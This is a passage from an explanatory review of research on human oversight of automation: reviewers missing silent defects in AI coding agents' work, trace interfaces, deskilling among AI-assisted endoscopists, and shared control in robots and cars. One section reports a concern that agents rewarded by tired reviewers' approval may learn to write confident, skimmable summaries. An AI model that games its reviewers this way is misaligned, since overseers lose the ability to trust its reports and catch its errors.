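| Stage reached | First round (36 cases) | Second round (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Did any extra checking | 33 | 32 |
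| Checked something relevant to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 10 | 18 |

One task shows why a sensible check can miss a defect. The program had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose the mistake. Entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund would, because the faulty program would give a balance of $50 instead of zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence that revealed a defect but did not realise what it meant.

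Participants saw their results after the first round. In the second, they fixed about half of the defects, up from just over a quarter, though they were no more likely to do extra checking and their confidence hardly changed. The feedback may have taught them what to look for, or it may only have made them suspicious, as suggested by one participant who began to expect "a trap".

Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many they fixed. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern fits Bainbridge's argument because it suggests that supervising an agent requires the skill people stop practising when the agent does the work.

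The participants who fixed a defect also spent longer on the task than those who missed it (10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8), though they presumably spent part of that time on the repair. They were not typing for 62% of their time, compared with 43% for those who missed the defect. An employer who judged oversight by keyboard activity could easily rate the better reviewers as the worse ones.

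A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a single correct program came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is tentative.

The 39% is not a general measure of human oversight either. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and participants had less to lose than programmers whose mistakes reach customers. The experiment had no group that wrote the programs without an agent, so it cannot show whether unaided programmers would have made fewer mistakes.

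### Giving reviewers a better record

People might catch more mistakes if agents explained their work better. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, investigated this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Their agent looked up information on the web instead of writing code, but it too left a trace, a long record of its reasoning and actions, and a person had to decide whether its answer was right.

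In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once using an existing interface. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer.

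The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants judged only 39% of the wrong answers correctly. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they judged 65% correctly. The comparison is rough because each design was tested on different tasks. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The programmers who treated a good plan as a sign of good code reasoned in much the same way.

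For the third study, the researchers built an interface around requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Time taken when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
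| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy came from correct answers, which participants rejected twice with the old interface and never with the new one. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. So the new interface helped people find errors faster, but did not help them find more. It also made them more confident when they were wrong, perhaps because it put a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported as met. The study was too small to rule out a useful improvement.

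### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (August 2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies design and use agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer." Agents produce more material than anyone can examine, so people approve it with less thought. They then get less practice at weighing evidence and doing the underlying work, and become less able to judge what the agent does next.

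Mitchell and colleagues worry that training could make this worse. If developers treat a tired reviewer's approval as a sign of success, agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Reviewers would then have even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this loop is possible but do not demonstrate it.

The proposed remedies fall into six groups, some for agent developers and others for employers:

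| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work, then shows all the related changes together |
| Behavioural monitoring | The employer plants known errors to see whether reviewers catch them |
| Training and exercises | People regularly do the underlying task without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | People take breaks and rotate between assisted and unassisted work |
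| Role design | The employer removes output targets that discourage careful review |

Practising without AI is the remedy closest to Bainbridge's advice to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Deliberately adding errors is more doubtful. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. If a visible failure keeps people alert only until the next success, an employer would also have to add errors very often.

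Some of the remedies would also reduce programmers' agency. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to evaluate performance. Allegheny's call screeners felt pressure to agree with their tool when managers tracked how often they overrode it. A programmer whose employer counts missed errors might instead reject good code to be safe. Strategic friction may be unpopular, since early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to stop them from relying on AI too much.

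One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often as part of a long plan. This difference shows only that adapting to agents may be harder.

The experiments from 2026 support part of the argument. They show that people often oversee agents poorly, but not that overseeing agents makes them worse. Showing that would require testing the same people over months or years. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that their coding skills were "getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". Such reports don't measure skill loss, but they are a reason to measure it, as researchers have done with endoscopists.

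### The case for supervising

The loss of practice might be worth accepting if supervision lets programmers concentrate on what to build. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while people used the agent more for running software, analysing data and writing documents.

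Knowing the subject still helped. Anthropic counted a session as a "verified success" if the person appeared to achieve their goal and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. People rated as novices at their task reached that standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for those rated intermediate or better. Experts also got more from each instruction, typically 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for novices.

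Formal training in programming mattered less than one might expect. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else 29%. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a program must enforce can do well without being able to write it. This suggests that a programmer who gets worse at writing code but better at understanding the problem may not lose much.

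Supervision also seems to increase output. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted Claude Code's auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), but the most productive programmers may have been the most likely to adopt it. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite a natural experiment by Sarkar in which organisations using an agent from the coding tool Cursor merged 26% more changes than those that did not. That comparison is probably fairer, though merging more code is good only if the code is sound.

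Neither output nor verified success shows whether people are overseeing agents well. A silent defect is one that passes the available tests, and most of the people who missed one in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were confident that their code was right. Anthropic's measure could count many such cases as verified successes. Finding what is wrong with a program that seems to work is also a different task from getting a program to work, which may help explain why programming skill mattered so much in the experiment and having a software job mattered so little in Anthropic's data.

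The best evidence that programmers stay involved comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier Anthropic study. New users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns (a turn is one instruction and the work that follows), while experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to let the agent act without approval, which new users did in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from approving each action to stepping in when something needs correcting.

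That is plausible, and it is what a human-on-the-loop design is supposed to achieve. But people who have turned approvals off can object only by interrupting, so some of the increase may be objections they would otherwise have made by refusing approval.

Longer turns, like longer plans, also give people more to object to, so the rise in interruptions from 5% of turns among new users to 9% among experienced users doesn't have to mean closer supervision. Suppose new users' turns contain five actions and experienced users' turns contain twelve, like those of the novices and experts in Anthropic's later study. New users would then interrupt once per 100 actions, and experienced users about 0.75 times. This is only an illustration, because experience with Claude Code is not the same as expertise in a task.

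Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less is appropriate when an agent makes fewer mistakes, but it could also mean that people have stopped noticing them. Distinguishing the two would require counting the mistakes that people missed.

Many of the programmers who now supervise agents learned by writing code themselves, and 13 of the 17 programmers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews had at least seven years' experience. Bainbridge noticed that the people monitoring the first automated plants had also done the work themselves, as manual operators. She warned that those systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

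## Endoscopists: constant AI assistance and unaided skill

Endoscopists who use AI still do their own work, unlike the plant operators Bainbridge worried about, who lost practice because a machine had taken over theirs. In a colonoscopy, the doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large intestine, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the intestine's wall on a screen. Software analyses the same live picture and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth that may turn into cancer. The doctor decides whether the box marks a real polyp and, if so, whether to remove it.

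Under Abbink and colleagues' strict definition, this is decision support, because the software helps the doctor notice things but does not steer the endoscope or remove anything. It feels like shared control because the doctor and the software examine the same live video at the same time. The software could not examine a patient alone. It can mark only what the camera shows, so it does not mark a polyp behind a fold that the doctor never opens up.

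The doctor therefore keeps full authority, does all the manual work, and gives up only part of the visual search. Because of this, endoscopists should be among the workers least likely to lose skill from using AI every day.

### Before and after AI in four Polish centres

The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a polyp that can become cancerous). Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

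Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined this rate at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After its introduction, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others as part of a separate trial. This let the researchers compare what the same doctors found without AI in the three months before and after its introduction, using 1,443 colonoscopies. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the system in place, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

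| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

If AI caused the decline, the decline also complicates the case for using AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that part of this gap may exist because doctors in such trials got worse at working without AI. In the Polish centres, AI appears to add 2.9 points over unaided work in the same months, but detection with AI was still 3.1 points lower than before AI arrived.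 Zhou replies that this explanation is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had been using AI too.

### What else could have lowered the rate

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the same time, and a lot else changed in these centres. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the appointments this freed for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

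In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani says the extra work may have left doctors tired or short of time. That is possible, but some of the new appointments replaced screening colonoscopies that the study had not counted, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less.

The change in patients seems more of a problem. Those who had a colonoscopy without AI in the second period were slightly younger (median age 59, down from 62), and doctors found adenomas in 15% of people under 60, compared with 36% of older people. A larger share were men, which should have raised the rate. The researchers adjusted for both age and sex, but their age adjustment only separated patients under 60 from older ones, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.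 Patients from a waiting list could easily have differed in other ways.

With AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before. This drop is also hard to explain by dependence alone, because doctors who had merely come to need the software should have done at least as well as before when they had it. They may have become less observant even with the software running, or something else about those months may have lowered detection on all days. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

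The decline was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's decline could be due to chance. The women account for roughly two-thirds of the missing detections. The researchers note that rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as one would expect if some of those starting rates had been unusually high by luck.

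Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. This seems the most plausible way AI could have caused the decline. In an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy videos when detection software was running. Doctors who get used to waiting for the software to draw a box may keep waiting when it is off. But as Zhou points out, the study that found the decline did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the tube, so it cannot show whether they searched less thoroughly.

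Whatever the cause, most of the missed growths were probably at an early stage. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues called it "hypothesis-generating", which is about right.

### Three years of mixed practice in Japan

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025), found no decline. It followed 53 endoscopists at a single Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023; the number of endoscopists comes from *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers then matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

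The researchers tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total that moves one way when a doctor finds an adenoma and the other way when they don't. A lasting change in its slope indicates that the doctor is getting better or worse. All groups improved with AI. Without it, doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the study also improved, while those who had started below 25% showed no significant change.

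This is reassuring, but it does not show that the better doctors learned anything from AI. They could have improved through ordinary practice over the three years, and the study had no group of doctors who never used AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the result but adds that the research team included developers of the software.

In February 2026 the journal published an exchange of letters about a more troubling pattern in the same data. Doctors had found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, as Henry and East (2026) pointed out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. They suggested the software distracts doctors by drawing attention to trivial growths. If so, a doctor's detection rate could rise while their patients became less safe.

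Okumura and colleagues answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that there were few cancers, 16 in the AI group and 31 in the other. The cancers also averaged about two centimetres across, too large for detection software to make much difference. They thought it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some way that the matching did not capture.

The percentages in the exchange (0.7% and 1.8% for cancer) make the gap look larger than it was. They appear to be shares of all growths found, because 31 cancers among 2,356 patients would be only 1.3%. Doctors using AI found more small growths, which would lower the cancer percentage for that group. For adenomas with severe cell changes, the counts were nearly equal, at 72 with AI and 79 without. The difference in cancers is still a little too large to dismiss as chance. The explanation in the reply is probably right, since it is hard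 to see how a box around a small polyp would make a doctor miss a two-centimetre tumour. But if the matching left one group with twice as many cancers, the study's other comparisons are less reliable too.

### After the software is gone

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) took AI away completely, which neither of the two earlier studies did. In their Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

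| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first phase and the last in either group. Of the six experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better.

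Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. A temporary decline would fit a change of habit better than a loss of ability.

But the trial does not rule out a lasting loss. For experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, which a less attentive doctor would be most likely to miss.

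There is even less evidence on doctors who learn with AI from the start. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally, but the study included only six people.

### Who relies on the software

The software's effect on skill presumably depends on how much a doctor relies on it. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists for *When AI Meets Expertise* and found large differences between career stages. Early-career doctors tended to respond to every alert and described the software as extra eyes. Mid-career doctors usually searched on their own and treated the software as a safety net. Most late-career doctors stopped using it, though several tried it again every few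 months to see whether it had improved.

Barkun and colleagues explain these differences by three kinds of trust: trust that the software finds polyps that matter, that it fits into doctors' work without distracting them, and that later versions will be better. Some doctors who doubted the first two kept using it because they expected it to improve. Much of the loss of trust came from false alarms. Some studies have counted 26 or 27 per colonoscopy, and although most last only a moment, each can distract the doctor from looking for polyps.

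Barkun and colleagues suggest that late-career doctors may find the alerts harder to handle partly because some mental abilities decline with age. A simpler possibility is that these doctors are right that the software adds little for them. It did not help the experienced Norwegians, and *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a randomised German trial with highly experienced doctors, also found no benefit. Zhou's hospital stopped using such a system after a three-month trial in which detection did not improve.

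Many endoscopists like AI assistance, though. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports a survey of 124 endoscopists at US veterans' hospitals. Nearly 78% liked the software, half thought it raised too many false alarms, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much.

The Canadian doctors could also switch the software off, which gave them more control than the Polish doctors, whose access to it depended on the date. But the doctors who rely on it most are those with the least experience of searching without it. A study of 19 experienced endoscopists cannot show how constant alerts affect someone who has not yet developed a systematic way of searching.

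### Programmers learning something new

An experiment with programmers gives clearer evidence about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 people learn Trio, a Python library (ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. All of them used Python regularly, and more than half had programmed for at least seven years, but none had used Trio. The researchers randomly gave half a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

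The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary, *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*. The AI group was about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer most needs when supervising an agent. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them alone, which probably made them better at finding errors.

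Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant:

| What participants did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
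| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who had no AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. The two groups differed in whether they used the AI to understand the code. Two people let it write the code and still got the best scores, because they then asked how the code worked. Those who kept asking for fixes spent the longest on the tasks and learned the least.

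These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach. The programmers who asked for explanations may have been the more curious or able ones, who would have scored well anyway.

Trials that randomly assign different kinds of help avoid this problem. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with about a thousand high-school students, in which an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot raised scores on maths practice by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. In another trial, 968 people improved considerably at responding with empathy when they practised with an AI system that assessed and coached them but did not do the exercise for them. Neither trial measured how hard people thought, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

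### What keeps a skill

Doing the task does not seem to be enough by itself to build or keep a skill. The programmers who spent the longest on their task learned the least, and if AI caused the Polish doctors' decline, it did so even though they handled the endoscope themselves throughout.

There is better evidence for doing the thinking oneself. For an endoscopist, that would mean searching the whole picture as if the software were not going to draw a box, then using it to catch what the search missed, as Barkun's mid-career doctors did. But the evidence comes mainly from people learning something new, and a doctor with 28 years' experience may need much less effort to keep a skill than a beginner needs to acquire it.

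The most common recommendation is regular practice without AI. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who search less may usefully spend more attention on exposing the whole intestinal wall and judging which growths matter. They also want hospitals to schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off, so that doctors can still manage when it fails or misleads them.

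After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still performed 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies without it. The Japanese centre also had AI in only half its rooms, and detection there did not decline. So either a great deal of unaided work failed to protect the Polish doctors' skill, or they had not lost any. Unaided sessions may work only if doctors use them to practise searching, rather than just doing their usual job with the software off.

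At the rates in the pooled trials, doctors would find adenomas in eight fewer of every 100 patients during such practice, when the AI is off. Many of those adenomas would be tiny, and according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces cancers or deaths. Simulated cases would let doctors practise without missing more adenomas in real patients.

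Making people practise unaided may also be hard. In two early pilots of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, between a quarter and a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Hospitals can at least switch the software off centrally, as the Polish centres did. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest that hospitals track each doctor's results with and without AI separately. Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for one period with AI and another without it.

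## Robots that share control with their operators

A robot that shares control moves the tool at the same time as the person holding it, unlike the polyp detectors in the last section, which only draw boxes on a screen. There has to be a way to decide whose movement counts, and engineers have worked on this problem in cars, operating theatres, remote handling and robots for disabled people.

*Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) traces remote handling, which preceded shared control, to nuclear research in the 1940s, when operators moved radioactive material from a safe distance. Mechanical linkages connected their hands to the gripper. The linkages limited how far away operators could stand but let them feel what the gripper touched. Later machines used electrical signals instead. With a computer between the hand and the tool, software could also contribute movements, either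 by blending its commands with the operator's or by pushing on the handle the operator is holding.

### Blending two commands

In input blending, the operator and the software each issue a command, and the robot carries out a weighted average of the two:

executed command = (1 − α) × operator's command + α × software's command

The software's share of control is α. If α is 0, the operator has full control, and if α is 1, the software does. Suppose a warehouse worker pushes a joystick to move a robot arm straight ahead at 10 centimetres per second. The software calculates that she is reaching for a box on the left, so its command is 10 centimetres per second to the left.

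| α | Forward speed (cm/s) | Leftward speed (cm/s) | Angle away from the worker's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0° |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 18° |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 45° |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 72° |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 90° |

If the software has picked the wrong box, the worker can try to cancel the leftward movement by pushing the joystick to the right. At α = 0.25, she needs a rightward command of only 3.3 centimetres per second, because three-quarters of that is 2.5. At α = 0.75, she would need 30, which is impossible if the joystick stops at 10. In general, if both commands have the same top speed, the operator cannot cancel a full-speed command from the software once α is above 0.5.

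Many systems adjust α, the software's share of control, during the task. They often raise it as the software becomes more confident about the operator's goal, according to *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025). This is sensible when the software is right about the goal, but it leaves the operator least able to correct the software when it is confident and wrong.

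Operators may also find it hard to tell what the software is doing. In a car that blends steering commands, the tyres can turn to a different angle from the one the driver chose at the wheel. Abbink and colleagues point out that this hides the software's activity unless the car provides other feedback, and that it gives the software final control over the steering. Some designers try to supply this feedback. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), for example, describes a robot arm that blends commands and also signals its planned movement to the operator.

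Some systems are meant to hide the software's work, though. In experimental heart surgery, a robot can move its instruments in time with the heartbeat while the surgeon operates on a still image of the heart. Someone who steers a wheelchair with brain signals may be unable to push against anything, so blending their commands with the software's is the practical choice.

### Sharing a wheel or a handle

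In haptic shared control, the person and the machine both apply force to the same wheel, pedal or handle ("haptic" means relating to touch). The position of that control still directs the vehicle or tool. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, describe a steering wheel that behaves as if a spring connected it to the angle the software recommends. In its simplest form:

guiding torque = stiffness × (recommended angle − actual angle)

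If the software recommends turning ten degrees left and the driver holds the wheel straight, the driver feels the wheel pull left, but the car keeps going straight because the tyres follow the wheel. The driver feels the disagreement before it affects the car, whereas under blending it would already have changed the car's direction.

This physical override works only while the driver can overpower the spring, so the spring's stiffness matters in much the same way as α. With no stiffness, the driver steers alone, and with a very stiff spring, the software practically does. A weak spring is easy to overrule but provides little help. Abbink, Mulder and Boer recommend keeping the forces below the maximum that a person can produce, but they found that designers mostly set them by trial and error. This can work well enough. In one experiment they cite, drivers with a guiding wheel followed their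 lane at least 30% better and needed to look at the road about 29% less. However, a driver who can overpower the wheel once may not be able to keep resisting it for a whole shift.

Surgical robots use a similar technique, virtual fixtures, which are software boundaries or paths that the surgeon can feel. Some push back when an instrument approaches tissue it should not touch, and others guide it along a planned route. Abbink and colleagues compare two robots for joint replacement. With ROBODOC, a human-on-the-loop system, the surgeon selects an implant and its position from a scan, then watches the robot cut the bone and can abort. With the RIO system, the surgeon moves the robotic arm to make the cut and feels resistance only when the tool starts to leave the planned area. Surgeons who use RIO therefore keep practising the cut, which ROBODOC would do for them.

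A virtual fixture is accurate only if the plan behind it is accurate. *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation* (2026) warns that inaccurate guidance can make performance worse, which matters in surgery because anatomy varies between patients. These robots are well suited to bone because it is rigid and hardly moves after the scan. Soft tissue moves and changes shape, so a boundary that was right before the operation may be wrong by the time the surgeon reaches it.

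### Rules for sharing control

Abbink and colleagues turned this experience into design rules. The person and the robot should each perceive directly how the other is shaping what they are trying to do, without waiting to see where the car or tool ends up. Designers should keep conflicts rare by modelling the robot's behaviour on how people act. When a conflict does occur, the person must have the time and ability to influence the robot. For instance, a wheelchair that chooses its own turns has to signal them early enough for the user to overrule it.

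Blending the operator's commands with the robot's breaks the rule about perception unless the designer adds feedback, and a high α also prevents the operator from prevailing over the robot. A steering wheel that guides the driver satisfies both rules if its forces are weak enough. Autopilot's last-second handovers left drivers no time to prevail. The same rules would suit software agents that edit a document while someone is working on it.

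Abbink and colleagues also want researchers to test shared control outside the conditions it was designed for. They expect it to improve safety most where conditions can suddenly exceed what the robot can handle, so a test on an easy road shows little about its main advantage.

### When taking turns is better

Shared control keeps the operator busy. If the machine can reliably recognise when it needs help and give enough warning, traded control is better, because the operator can safely do something else until then. Drivers may need 10 to 30 seconds to get ready to take over. Mercedes-Benz met this condition in 2021 by limiting its system to certain stretches of motorway at up to 60 kilometres an hour, where it could give ten seconds' notice.

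De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink debated in front of their students for about ten years whether most driving meets this condition. They published the debate as *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022), in which Abbink defends haptic shared control, de Winter attacks it and Petermeijer looks for common ground.

Abbink's most striking evidence comes from a driving simulator in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who were sharing control stayed in their lane, while all those who had handed over control went off the road. De Winter replies that a total failure at the worst possible moment is rare, and that shared control achieves little the rest of the time. On a narrow road, drivers whose steering wheel guided them averaged 7.4 centimetres from the lane centre, compared with 8.7 centimetres without guidance. They also drove faster (113 kilometres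 an hour instead of 106), which could offset some of the safety benefit.

De Winter's best argument concerns emergencies. In another simulator experiment, a car had to swerve around a pedestrian. De Winter used the results to estimate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 such emergencies if the software steered correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%:

| Who steers | Expected collisions per 1,000 emergencies |
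|---|---|
| The software alone, with the wheel disconnected | 10 |
| Driver and software, with strong guidance | 55 |
| Driver and software, with weak guidance | 228 |

The arrangement that made it easiest for the driver to overrule the software led to the most collisions, and the safest one gave the driver no influence. These estimates rely on a simulator and an assumed failure rate, but de Winter argues that full automation would still do better even if it steered wrongly in a quarter of emergencies. This is a serious objection to the idea that a worker's override always makes a system safer, because sometimes the person reacts too slowly and the override interferes with the software.

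Drivers have preferred shared control to traded control in the few direct comparisons. On a test track, Petermeijer and colleagues had drivers use the same steering software with each type of control, and had it pass uncomfortably close to a parked car. With traded control, drivers took over, which switched the software off, while with shared control they could correct the path and leave it on, though they felt the wheel resist. They preferred shared control. In heavy traffic around Minneapolis, drivers preferred an accelerator pedal that pushed back against their foot over a cruise control system they had to keep switching on again.

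Petermeijer concludes that people and machines should trade control where the surroundings are simple and the machine can give plenty of warning, and share it where the machine's limits are unclear and conditions change quickly. That seems right, and it means the best design for a job can change as automation improves. A warehouse with marked aisles may already suit traded control, while a building site probably doesn't yet.

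Shared control may also preserve skill less well than expected. Abbink expects drivers who keep steering to stay skilled, but de Winter cites research showing that physically guiding people's movements does not help them learn those movements and may even hinder them. Petermeijer also warns that a driver could have both hands on the wheel while thinking about something else.

### The feeling of control at five settings

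Collier and colleagues measured how α affects the sense of agency. They had 24 people, most of them under 30, use a joystick to guide a robot arm to a small can. The researchers set α to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 without telling participants the value. After trying each setting, participants rated four statements, such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm."

The software had the can's location and always steered straight towards it. The system blended only the direction of the two commands. The joystick set the speed, and the arm stopped if the participant let go. So even at α = 1, participants could start and stop the arm, but they had no influence on its direction.

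The sense of agency fell as α rose, most steeply in the middle of the range. Ratings dropped clearly from 0.25 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.75. The differences from 0 to 0.25 and from 0.75 to 1 were too small to distinguish from chance, although a larger experiment might detect them.

The angle between the participant's command and the arm's movement may help explain this pattern. Collier and colleagues found that participants felt less in control when this angle was larger. In the warehouse example, each step between α = 0.25 and α = 0.75 adds about 27 degrees, while the first and last steps each add about 18. If so, a small amount of blending would feel like the operator's own movement with a slight correction, but that feeling would fade quickly as blending increased. The experiment did not test this explanation, and the angles would change differently if the two commands were closer together.

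Unlike the sense of agency, performance improved at high values of α, where the arm took shorter paths. Across all 120 trials, longer paths were associated with a stronger sense of agency (r = 0.52). Collier and colleagues interpret this as a possible trade-off between performance and agency. But α affects both, so the correlation does not show that improving one requires reducing the other. In some trials at high α, participants took a nearly ideal path and still rated their agency above neutral. The software also never aimed at the wrong object. If it had, a high α would have worsened performance as well as agency.

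Participants could usually tell two settings apart when α differed by 0.2, but most thought the settings were the same when α differed by 0.1. Therefore, an employer could probably raise α from 0.5 to 0.6 without most operators noticing.

The researchers then gave participants a dial to set α. It started at 0.5, and in 54% of the 192 attempts the average setting was at or near 0.5. In another 20% it was around 1, and in 5% it was 0. In two-thirds of the attempts, participants didn't change the setting during the attempt. They may have liked the middle setting, or they may have been too busy steering to adjust it. In either case, a dial gives workers less control than it appears to if most of them leave it at a setting someone else chose.

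People who need such robots may value control even more. Collier and colleagues cite a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm either manually or fully automatically. The automatic version took much less effort, but those who used the manual version were more satisfied at the end.

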